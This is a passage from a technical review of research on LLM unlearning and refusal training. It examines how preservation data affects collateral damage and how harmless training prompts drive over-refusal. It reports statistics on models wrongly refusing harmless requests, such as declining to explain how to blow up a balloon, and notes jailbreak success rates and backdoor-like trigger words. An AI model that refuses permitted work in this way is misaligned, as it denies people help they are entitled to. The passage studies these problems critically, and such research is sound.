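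The omitted facts don't clearly fit the pattern of damage shrinking with distance. With the shorter request, their score fell to 0.624, hardly lower than the score for facts about entirely different authors. Forgetting one fact about a person therefore did almost no extra damage to other facts about that person. TOFU's authors resemble one another and its questions share a format, so the distances between them may be too small for the decline to appear.

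Kim and colleagues tried to match unlearning requests more closely to a model's knowledge. They prompted the model for facts about each author, turned its statements into questions, asked follow-up questions, and dropped answers that it did not give consistently. Even then, 54 per cent of the resulting facts were absent from the original forget set. The share was 68 per cent with a method from an earlier benchmark and 91 per cent with unchecked facts that a language model produced from memory. In a diagnostic test, damage to retained facts followed the same order. The loss rose from 0.45 by 0.11 with Kim and colleagues' method, 0.31 with the benchmark method, and 3.53 with the unchecked facts.

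Kim and colleagues' full unlearning runs gave less orderly results. With gradient ascent, the probability of retained answers ended at 0.621 for the 54-per-cent set, 0.368 for the 68-per-cent set and 0.527 for the 91-per-cent set. These runs reached different levels of forgetting, so they are hard to compare. Adding a retain loss raised the three figures to 0.781, 0.768 and 0.759. Preservation data apparently compensated for much of the mismatch, at least on the kind of facts it contained.

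### Requests that name a work

Some unlearning requests do not list facts to remove. For example, a songwriter may ask a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song, and someone must then decide which text to unlearn. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call this task forget-set curation. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs and 50 books. They gave a model 100 characters of a work and counted the next 100 as extractable if the model assigned the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001. Each request covered 50 works that the model could partly reproduce, and the model was supposed to remain able to reproduce the others.

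They built some forget sets by searching training corpora for text that overlapped with the requested works. Parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up", for example, appeared in at least 147 documents in one corpus, and copies elsewhere turned up in a Python file and a restaurant review. As a stress test, they also built forget sets directly from the evaluation passages. The table shows averages across three models. It includes SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, and the average change on six general tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and coding.

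| Source of forget set | Algorithm | Requested passages suppressed (%) | Other passages suppressed (%) | General tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Evaluation passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Evaluation passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
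| Evaluation passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

The damage spread even when the forget set was the exact target text. Across six models, training with SimNPO on the evaluation passages suppressed 99.4 per cent of the requested passages and 86.3 per cent of the others. Jha and colleagues suggest that the works share supporting text in the training data, but they did not test this. In the keyword-search rows, the same forget sets produced almost no forgetting with one algorithm and almost complete forgetting with another, so a forget set's effect also depends on the algorithm.

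The figures for other passages need careful interpretation, because a mild, general weakening of verbatim recall could remove many passages from the count. One hundred characters of English are roughly 25 tokens, so if each token's probability falls by about 9 per cent, the probability of the whole continuation falls tenfold, enough to move a passage from 0.01 to the threshold. The UNDIAL results are consistent with this explanation: scores on the general tests hardly changed, while most of the other songs and books became unextractable.

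### Forgotten words in harmless questions

An unlearned model can also fail a harmless question because the question contains a word from the forget set. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU by replacing one wrong answer in each with a name for the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the hazardous biology papers. In a question about facial nerve damage, for instance, they replaced a plausible but incorrect symptom with the virus's name.

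The change should make a question slightly easier, since it swaps a tempting wrong answer for an irrelevant one. The original Zephyr-7B model improved, but the unlearned models, trained with Wikitext as preservation data, got much worse. The last two columns concern a remedy that adds noise during training.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with virus name | MMLU, noise added in training | With virus name, noise added in training |
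|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | | |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 55.8 | 29.4 | 55.5 | 48.0 |

RMU and NPO score one point apart on the ordinary test. Adding one irrelevant term widens the gap to 18 points and brings NPO close to chance. Ling and colleagues found a similar weakness by placing a whole hazardous question before each harmless one, but here a single name was enough. *BLUR* (2025) extends the substitution to lists of terms from several forget sets. It also reports that unlearned models give much less of the retained information when a forget question and a retain question appear in the same prompt.

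Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears. RMU's objective doesn't limit the scrambling of activations to dangerous questions, so the model can learn to scramble them in response to the words themselves. The retain loss acts as a defence, but it can train the model to ignore a trigger word only if the preservation data includes that word in harmless text. General Wikipedia text contains few harmless questions with virology terms.

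The remedy adds small random noise to the reference model's activations on retain text, which makes the unlearned model less sensitive to such disturbances. It recovered 5 points for RMU and almost 19 for NPO, and barely changed scores on ordinary MMLU. But the models relearned the hazardous knowledge faster when Dang and colleagues fine-tuned them on a few forget examples.

Inserting a virus name into a nerve question is artificial, but Peleg and colleagues found the same weakness with natural questions. For example, they asked about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor, which shares its name with the space shuttle. When the retain set contained no questions of this kind, RMU lowered the score on them from 70 to 56, and gradient difference lowered it to 42. RMU lowered the general knowledge score by only two points, from 86 to 84.

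A prediction based on the average topic of a set of passages would probably miss this kind of damage, because one word in a question about anatomy or oceans hardly changes the average. Dang and colleagues found a way to guess which words are risky. They compared the embeddings of two-word phrases from the forget documents with those of the documents they came from. The more similar a phrase was to its document, the more harm it did when they inserted it into MMLU questions. Developers could rank phrases this way before training to choose which terms to include in harmless retain examples.

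## What changes when the retain set is swapped for another?

Several teams have swapped the retain set while keeping the forget set and the algorithm the same, so any change in the damage comes from the preservation data. The choice clearly matters, but the teams disagree about which examples to choose.

In 2024, RMU's developers used Wikitext as the retain set instead of their harmless biology papers, to avoid teaching the model the removed knowledge again. They had already used keywords to filter hazardous topics out of those papers. They also left out harmless computing text, which they had collected by searching GitHub for terms such as "databases" and "operating systems".

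Computing subjects suffered as well as virology. With the first release of the method, Yi-34B's score fell from 84 to 46 on computer security and from 67 to 52 on college computer science, while its overall MMLU score fell by only four points. The developers blamed the retain text, since Wikitext gives the training no information about where hazardous knowledge ends and ordinary virology begins. They released their unused biology and computing texts and encouraged others to try them.

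### Three kinds of neighbour

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested the choice most directly. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 150 questions and answers about ten famous people. They also built three neighbour sets, which contain questions that resemble the forget set but that the model should still answer. If the forget set asks when J. K. Rowling was born, the neighbours include:

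- questions about people in the same profession, such as the river on which Mark Twain worked as a steamboat pilot (150 questions in all)
- questions about linked people, such as Emma Watson's first lead role, where "linked" means that the two Wikipedia pages link to each other (182 questions)
- questions with the same sentence form, such as when Nelson Mandela was born (212 questions)

To compare the sentence form of two questions, the researchers had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder. They then calculated the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other. The similarity is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer question. Two questions count as having the same form if they score at least 0.75 and different forms if they score 0.4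 or less. The profession and linked sets contain only questions whose form differs from those in the forget set, which separates form from subject.

This measures spelling more than grammar or meaning. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" are two edits apart and score about 0.9, although they ask for different facts. "What is X's date of birth?" asks for the same fact as the first question but can't score above 0.65 against it, because it is much longer.

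Methods that cause more forgetting usually do more damage. To compare methods fairly, Chang and Lee tuned each one until its forgetting score was between 0.65 and 0.75, up from 0.30 for the original model. The score combines word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of that answer, and two measures of meaning. The table shows the percentage of the same combined score that the model lost on each neighbour set when trained without a retain set. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

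| Method | Same profession | Linked person | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| DPO | 70 | 76 | 82 |

Questions with the same form as those in the forget set lost most with every method, even when Chang and Lee varied the learning rate and the number of epochs. Questions that also shared the forget set's subject lost even more. Chang and Lee report the same pattern for TOFU's invented authors, but the scores in their appendix show the opposite for three of the four methods. With gradient ascent, for example, questions about other authors lost 42 per cent and same-form questions lost 35. Unless a column label is wrong, only the experiment with real people supports the finding.

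It is also unclear whether form itself causes the damage. Two questions with the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a birth date, and unlearning may weaken the model's recall of birth dates in general. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions to test this, gradient ascent still cut the same-form group's score by 56 per cent, against 49 per cent for questions of a different form, so the exact wording can't explain all of the damage. But the same-form group lost more because it had started higher, and both groups ended with almost the same score, 0.310 and 0.313.

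Another of their tests gives better evidence that subject matters less than researchers had assumed. They asked questions of the same form about people, companies and products. After training on "I don't know", questions about people lost 77 per cent, those about companies 86 and those about products 91. The forget set was about people, so questions about people should have lost the most if closeness of subject drove the damage. The original model also knew the companies and products less well, which may have made that knowledge easier to dislodge.

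### Nine combinations of training and test questions

Chang and Lee then used each neighbour set in turn as the retain set and tested each resulting model on all three sets. They did this with the ordinary training loss and with the KL retain loss. The table shows the percentage lost, averaged over the four unlearning methods and calculated from the scores Chang and Lee report.

| Retain set | Retain loss | Same-profession questions | Linked-person questions | Same-form questions |
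|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 57 | 58 | 66 |
| Same profession | training loss | 55 | 57 | 62 |
| Linked person | training loss | 50 | 50 | 61 |
| Same form | training loss | 50 | 54 | 47 |
| Same profession | KL | 62 | 59 | 64 |
| Linked person | KL | 62 | 60 | 67 |
| Same form | KL | 54 | 54 | 58 |

On same-form questions, the same-form retain set beat the average of the other two sets by 14.7 points with the training loss and by 7.35 points with KL. With KL, it was also the best set for the other two kinds of question. The other two sets gave almost no protection with KL, and on same-profession questions the model did slightly worse with them than with no retain set.

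Even with the best retain set, the model lost an average of 47 per cent on same-form questions with the training loss and 58 per cent with KL. The same-form set protected these questions better on average than the same-profession set, but the reverse was true in two of the eight pairings of method and retain loss.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because of several features of the design. The same-form set was the largest of the three. Chang and Lee don't mention separating training questions from test questions, so a model may have been tested on questions it trained on, which would favour each set on its own kind of question. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the same-profession set gave no such advantage on same-profession questions. The range for matched forgetting is also fairly wide. In one check with DPO, raising the forgetting score from 0.600 to 0.622 increased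 the loss on same-form questions from 58 to 70 per cent, so a small difference in forgetting between two runs could look like an effect of the retain set.

The experiments cover only facts about people and other named things, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chang and Lee leave open whether sentence form matters as much for hazardous knowledge or copyrighted text.

### Larger and more varied retain sets

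A retain set could also combine several kinds of neighbour. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) tried this in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* with 98 questions about 20 little-known people, including the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. The direct neighbours were facts about things linked to each person, such as Florence, where Varchi was born, and the indirect neighbours were facts about people in the same profession. They unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and DPO, and scored every model on one test that mixed both kinds of neighbour with general knowledge.

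The indirect set preserved more than the direct set with all three algorithms. But the indirect set had 1,144 questions, compared with 364 in the direct set, so its size could explain the result. A balanced mix of the two did no better, although Bushipaka and colleagues recommend varied retain sets in their conclusion.

Their experiments also show that the size of a retain set can change how much a model forgets. When each epoch paired the 98 forget questions with only 98 retain questions, the models preserved their other knowledge but forgot little. When each epoch went through all 1,801 retain questions, the trainer repeated the forget questions about 18 times so that every retain question had a pair, and the models forgot far more. If two retain sets differ in size, a comparison between them can therefore also reflect different amounts of unlearning.

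How forget and retain questions were paired also affected the results, with the retain set unchanged. With DPO, matching each forget question to retain questions about the same person's neighbours raised the forgetting score by 12 per cent without any loss of other knowledge.

### Weighting by internal closeness

A trainer can keep the same retain set but use some of its examples more often. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Should LLMs Forget*, as part of an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning. The method rewards the model for refusing forget questions and for answering retain questions with the facts. They drew on Dolgova and Stich's finding that damage increases with closeness to the forget set.

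Before the reinforcement learning starts, they run every retain example through the model once and record its internal representation. They then measure the distance from that representation to the average of the forget examples. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for less in directions where the forget examples already vary a great deal. After ranking the retain examples from nearest to farthest, they draw each one with a probability proportional to

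w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank/K)

where K is the number of examples that receive extra weight and β sets how much they receive. If β is 2 and K is 200, training uses the nearest example about three times as often as a distant one, and the hundredth nearest twice as often.

Xu and colleagues tested the weighting on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about well-known people, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so they should be high for retained neighbours and low for forgotten facts. The original model scored 87.6 on the neighbours.

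| Algorithm | Retain sampling | Retained neighbours | Forgotten facts, overall | Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | uniform | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO | weighted | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | uniform | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO | weighted | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

The weighting recovered about six points on the neighbours and hardly changed overall forgetting. But with both algorithms, prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts succeeded more often. This fits the worry of RMU's developers that retain text close to the target can bring back some of the removed knowledge. The effect doesn't show up in the overall score because forgetting improved on direct questions. With GRPO, the weighting mostly repaired damage from another part of the method, which had lowered the neighbour score from 70.4 to 65.3.

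Giving near examples extra weight helped on near questions, compared with uniform sampling. Xu and colleagues did not try weighting by wording or topic, so we can't tell whether internal representations are a better guide than either. They chose the Mahalanobis distance over two alternatives because it best separated forget examples from retain examples, which is a different task from predicting which retain examples training will damage.

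### Choosing examples by their gradients

Gradients give a more direct estimate of how unlearning will affect an example. As in Kim and colleagues' analysis, unlearning harms the model's performance on a retain example when that example's gradient points in a similar direction to the forget examples' gradients, and improves it when they point in opposite directions.

*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to select both the forget set and the retain set from a large body of text. Its method, RASLIK, puts the examples whose gradients are most similar to that of the unwanted output in the forget set, and those whose gradients are most opposed to it in the retain set. Training on these retain examples pushes the weights in the same direction as the forgetting does, so the two terms of the objective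 don't conflict, but by the same reasoning these are the examples that least need protection.

The results were mixed. With OLMo-2-7B, gradient ascent and the ordinary retain loss, RASLIK scored higher on retention than selection by text embeddings (0.555 against 0.485) but forgot somewhat less. With the KL loss, retention was almost the same, at 0.572 and 0.574, and RASLIK forgot slightly more. Each method chose both the forget set and the retain set, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the retain set.

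Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, separated the two choices. Their method also starts from a few examples of unwanted output, and it chooses the retain set in three steps:

1. Subtract from each candidate's gradient the part that lies along the average forget gradient.
2. Group the candidates into 10 or 20 clusters by what remains of their gradients.
3. From each cluster, pick ten examples whose gradients together best reproduce the cluster's average.

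The resulting small sample represents the whole pool, whereas RASLIK picks examples from one extreme. The team used two pools, one with 200 biosecurity questions mixed with 20,000 medical instructions and the other with 100 Harry Potter questions mixed with about 15,000 general instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each pool, unlearned with SimNPO, and swapped the sets the two methods had chosen. Utility combines three measures of answer quality on 200 held-out examples, and higher is better.

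| Forget set | Retain set | Utility, biosecurity | Utility, Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | GRACE | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| GRACE | RASLIK | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| RASLIK | GRACE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| RASLIK | RASLIK | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Replacing GRACE's retain set while keeping its forget set lowered utility by 0.06 on both tasks. Forgetting scores stayed between 0.95 and 0.98, so weaker forgetting doesn't explain the drop. But 0.06 is not a large difference for this setup. When Bushipaka and colleagues varied the number of clusters, GRACE's utility ranged from 0.52 to 0.57 on biosecurity and from 0.43 to 0.48 on Harry Potter, and the swap used the best setting for each task.

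The method's first step uses a subtraction to steer the retain set away from the forget direction. Removing it lowered forgetting from 0.95 to 0.91 on biosecurity and from 0.96 to 0.93 on Harry Potter, while utility rose by 0.01 on both tasks. The subtraction therefore improved forgetting without preserving more utility. Removing the clustering changed nothing with SimNPO. The method's advantage over RASLIK probably comes from choosing typical examples instead of the most opposed ones.

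Gradient overlap can also guide the choice of what to forget. *GUARD* scores each forget example by the inner product of its gradient and the retain set's average gradient. This score estimates how much forgetting the example will harm retained knowledge.

### Meaning, wording or internal representation

Su and colleagues found that damage shrank with distance in topic, whereas Chang and Lee found that sentence form mattered more than profession or personal links. The results may differ because each study could only detect the effects of what varied in its data. Su and colleagues used Wikipedia passages, which cover very different topics in much the same style. Chang and Lee used short questions that varied widely in sentence form but were mostly about famous people, so their topics were fairly close.

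The teams also measured damage on different data. Xu and colleagues tested close neighbours, which favours a retain set of close neighbours. The GRACE tests used held-out examples from a broad pool, which favours a representative sample. A developer who wants to protect both kinds of knowledge may need both kinds of retain data, but neither team tested that combination.

In theory, gradient overlap is the best guide of those tried because it estimates the harm directly, while topic, wording and internal representations are indirect signs of it. In practice, it takes a lot of compute and is approximate. GRACE and RASLIK compress millions of gradient values per example into 65,536, and the estimate holds only for small steps. Internal representations need just one pass through the model, and they can reflect both topic and wording. But Chang and Lee did not measure representations, and Xu and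 colleagues did not measure sentence form, so their results can't show which is the better guide.

Unlearning is likely to damage an example that overlaps heavily with the material being removed, but whether that example is safe to train on depends on its content. A question about Mandela's birth date has the same form as one about Rowling's but reveals nothing about Rowling, so a trainer can preserve one and remove the other. Introductory virology is harder to separate from hazardous virology, because the second builds on the first. GRACE's high forgetting score with a medical retain set suggests that related text doesn't necessarily undo unlearning. However, that score covers only the 200 questions the model had recently been trained on, whereas RMU's developers wanted to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge that a model had learned in pretraining. Developers can also search for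 questions the model fails after unlearning and add them to the retain set, so that they don't have to predict the damage from any measure of similarity.

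## Do the harmless prompts in refusal training decide what a model wrongly refuses?

The harmless prompts largely determine what a model wrongly refuses, at least among requests that resemble them. In several experiments, changing these prompts shifted the rate of wrong refusals by tens of percentage points. However, when wrong refusals fall, the improvement often doesn't extend to other kinds of harmless requests, and the model usually answers a few more harmful ones.

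### How refusal training teaches the wrong rule

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as

L = α · L_refuse(harmful requests) + (1 − α) · L_answer(harmless requests)

The ratio (1 − α)/α corresponds to λ. If α is 1, the harmless requests have no effect, and a model can reach the lowest loss by refusing everything. Adding ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe, prevents this, but the model can still learn a shortcut. Suppose the word "kill" appears in fifty harmful training requests and no harmless ones. The model can then refuse every request containing the word without making a mistake in training, and it may go on to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a computer process. Borderline examples, which look harmful but aren't, make this shortcut produce errors during training.

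Xue and colleagues measured how far such associations spread. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then reworded the cleaned requests in steps, until the cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

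Before training, an uncensored Llama 3 model refused 4 per cent of the cleaned requests and 2 per cent of the most distant rewordings. After training, it refused 100 and 96 per cent with α at 1, and 71 and 45 per cent with α at 0.2. The harmless data narrowed the refusals, but the model still refused requests that shared innocent details with the harmful ones most often.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had already found that ordinary requests don't prevent this problem. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals. A few hundred were enough to make the model much safer. With 2,000, more than half of its answers to 50 safe but alarming-looking prompts showed what they call exaggerated safety. Standard tests did not reveal this. On BoolQ,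 a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2 without the safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000.

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that models wrongly refused harmless prompts because the training data contained too few borderline examples. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they varied the harmful examples and kept the harmless ones fixed. It does show that ten ordinary requests for every harmful one were not enough to prevent wrong refusals.

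The 50 prompts came from an early version of XSTest, which became a standard benchmark for over-refusal. The full version has 250 safe prompts. Some use words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), some use figures of speech ("kill time"), and others name a harmless target, such as weeds in a garden. *XSTest* (2023) attributes the wrong refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to certain words and phrases. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, replying that the question was not meaningful.

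### Adding harmless look-alikes

WildJailbreak, the training dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, supplies borderline examples in bulk. It contains 262,000 prompts with answers, in four groups:

- direct harmful requests
- direct harmless requests that share words or topics with harmful ones
- jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play
- harmless requests in the same kind of disguise

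The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and different parts of WildJailbreak. The table shows what percentage of safe XSTest prompts and disguised harmless requests each model refused, and what percentage of jailbreaks succeeded.

| WildJailbreak data used | XSTest refused | Disguised harmless refused | Jailbreaks successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 | 71.0 |
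| All four groups | 8.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Both harmful groups | 10.0 | 54.4 | 0.2 |
| Direct harmful only | 10.4 | 2.0 | 58.2 |
| Direct harmful and harmless | 6.4 | 1.2 | 57.5 |
| Jailbreaks only | 7.2 | 54.8 | 1.0 |
| Jailbreaks and disguised harmless | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Adding the disguised harmless requests to the jailbreaks in the training data cut wrong refusals of such requests from 54.8 to 2.8 per cent and raised successful jailbreaks by only 1.5 percentage points. Without them, the model learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. The test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, which favours this result.

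XSTest scores hardly changed. The largest effect of harmless look-alikes was to cut refusals from 10.4 to 6.4 per cent, or by ten prompts out of 250. Training on direct harmful requests without look-alikes raised refusals by two points, far less damage than Bianchi and colleagues saw. The two teams used different models, graders and amounts of general data, so it's unclear which of these differences protected the model.

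Borderline training examples also need helpful answers, which a model that refuses too much may not provide. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a procedure that samples four answers to each disguised harmless request and keeps the request if at least one answer isn't a refusal. The model refused 17.5 per cent of the time. If it were equally likely to refuse every prompt, all four answers would be refusals for about 0.1 per cent of prompts (0.175⁴), but the procedure dropped 9 per cent. The dropped prompts must therefore be mainly ones that the model refuses almost every time, which are the ones where it most needs correcting.

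### Swapping the harmless part of the mix

Xue and colleagues kept the harmful training data fixed and changed the harmless data. One version used about 22,000 Alpaca instructions, and the other used only 248 prompts, made by removing the harmful content from the harmful training requests. The table shows results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. The first four rows give the percentage of prompts it wrongly refused, and the last row gives the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse.

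| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, general requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| SQL-1K, database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard borderline prompts | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| SorryBench, harmful requests | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched prompts did far better with about a hundredth of the data, although refusals were still more common than before training. Xue and colleagues suggest that the matched prompts helped so much with database queries because words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous in computer security but are routine in database work.

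The Alpaca run is a weak comparison. A model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse 96 per cent of school mathematics problems, and Bianchi and colleagues saw nothing comparable with 20,000 instructions from the same source. The Alpaca data may have had too little influence for some reason other than the choice of prompts. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify an answer.

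A second test in the same work is more convincing because it starts from the same prompts and changes only how closely they match the harmful ones. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1 per cent to 54.6 per cent when each matched prompt could lose one detail, and to 60.3 per cent when it could lose any number. The share of harmful requests that got past the model fell from 8.0 per cent to 3.5 and 4.2 per cent respectively. Closer harmless data therefore reduced wrong refusals but let more harmful requests through, much as retain text close to the forget set can weaken unlearning.

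In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of harmless data for training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. Training on about 40,000 harmful prompts and no harmless ones raised refusals of the targeted requests from 9 to 85 per cent. It also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 2 to 74 per cent, even though all the training prompts were about politics.

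López-Ávila and colleagues then added harmless data with a KL penalty. With about 5,000 general prompts and answers from another model, XSTest refusals remained at 15.2 per cent in one setting and 25.2 per cent in another. When they replaced those answers with the model's own, refusals fell to 5.2 and 4.4 per cent, while unsafe answers on other benchmarks rose modestly. The prompts were almost identical, so the answers matter as well as the prompts. Marek and colleagues, by contrast, found that a KL penalty worked equally well on text from another developer. López-Ávila and colleagues also filtered refusals out of the new answers, so the improvement may be due to the source of the answers, their quality, or both.

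Adding nearly 12,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous lowered refusals on XSTest more than adding the general prompts with outside answers did. Their effect on safety is uncertain because the paper's text reports fewer unsafe answers than with refusal data alone, but the matching figure's caption reports more.

For their sharpest test, López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and one harmless. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to the training data cut wrong refusals on 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.9 to 4.2 per cent. Correct refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent. The researchers caution that their training mixtures differ in more than one respect, and almost all of these results come from one model and one topic.

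The harmless examples used as preservation data can also affect how a model answers harmful requests, which is the behaviour safety training is meant to change. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) presents a dataset in which 65.2 per cent of the answers to borderline prompts end with a harmless phrase like "I hope this helps". A Llama 3.1 model trained on the whole dataset ended 20 per cent of its safe answers to jailbreaks in the same way, while a model trained only on the safety part never did.

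### The retain set in circuit breaking

Some safety methods change a model's activations instead of teaching it to write refusals. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction, which interrupts the harmful answer. Like RMU, the method also penalises changes in activations on a retain set.

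Their retain set contains UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, and the XSTest prompts themselves. For Llama 3, which already refused many harmful requests, they added examples of refusals so that training would preserve that behaviour too. Removing only these refusals lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent but made general ability worse. They did not report a run without UltraChat or without XSTest, so this comparison can't show how the harmless data affected over-refusal.

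XSTest was part of the training data and so could not serve as a fair test, so Zou and colleagues used 500 non-toxic requests from real conversations with GPT-4. Circuit breaking raised the refusal rate on these requests from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama 3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent for a Mistral model.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, varied the harmless part of the training data. They applied circuit breaking to Qwen2.5-7B, with extra training data against multi-message jailbreaks. They then added borderline prompts, with helpful answers from GPT-4o, to the retain set. The prompts came from a 500-prompt sample of OR-Bench, a benchmark of 80,000 automatically generated prompts. In the table, the first four score columns show the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the last two show the success rate of multi-message attacks.

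| Training | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | ActorAttack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 76.0 | 62.0 |
| No borderline data | 20.4 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| Borderline data | 18.0 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Borderline data and extra loss | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 16.0 |

The borderline data cut wrong refusals on OR-Bench by almost 28 points, even though Lu and colleagues had filtered out prompts that overlapped with the test. Wrong refusals also fell on PHTest, whose prompts are also machine-generated. On the two benchmarks with hand-written prompts, wrong refusals fell by only 2.4 points on XSTest and rose by 2.3 points on OKTest. A developer who took both the retain data and the test from OR-Bench would have thought the problem was almost solved.

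The method in the last row of the table adds a loss that pushes the activations for refusals away from those for the borderline prompts. With the same prompts, this lowered refusals by a further 7.6 points on XSTest and 11.6 on OKTest. How a method uses harmless examples can matter as much as which examples it has. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls borderline data the most straightforward remedy but reports that simple changes to training have not brought substantial improvement.

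### Reasoning lost to safety data

Refusal training can also weaken abilities unrelated to refusing. The clearest evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call this loss a safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training.

The loss of reasoning accuracy depends heavily on the safety dataset. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that average reasoning accuracy fell by 30.91 per cent after training on DirectRefusal, which consists of short, standard refusals, and by 7.09 per cent after training on SafeChain, whose answers include long reasoning about safety. DirectRefusal made the model safer than SafeChain did, so the comparison doesn't hold safety constant. *Safety Tax* suggests the gap may also exist because SafeChain's answers came from a related reasoning model and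 were closer to what the trained model would have written anyway.

A later experiment in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. The paper describes rewriting safety data to better match the style of the model being trained. Fine-tuning on the rewritten data gave higher average reasoning accuracy than fine-tuning on the original data, by 30.2 per cent for the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2 per cent for R1-ACT. Reasoning ability also declined more when the safety data was further from the model's own distribution.

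Lu and colleagues also found losses in an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. After fine-tuning on refusals, its score fell from 50 to 40 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 40.0 to 35.1 on a coding test. Their own method, which has a retain set, left both scores almost unchanged and stopped more attacks. However, a 10-point drop on AIME may be only three problems, and the two runs differ in method as well as data.

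These experiments changed the safety examples or the whole method. None of them kept the refusals fixed and varied only the harmless examples, for instance by adding math problems with full solutions, so they can't show how much of the reasoning loss better preservation data would prevent.

### Other languages and specialist fields

The rate of wrong refusals varies between languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) tested several models on harmless prompts in different languages and found that Llama 2 models generally refused more often in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. The paper attributes this to uneven safety training, but it compares finished models whose training data differed in many ways.

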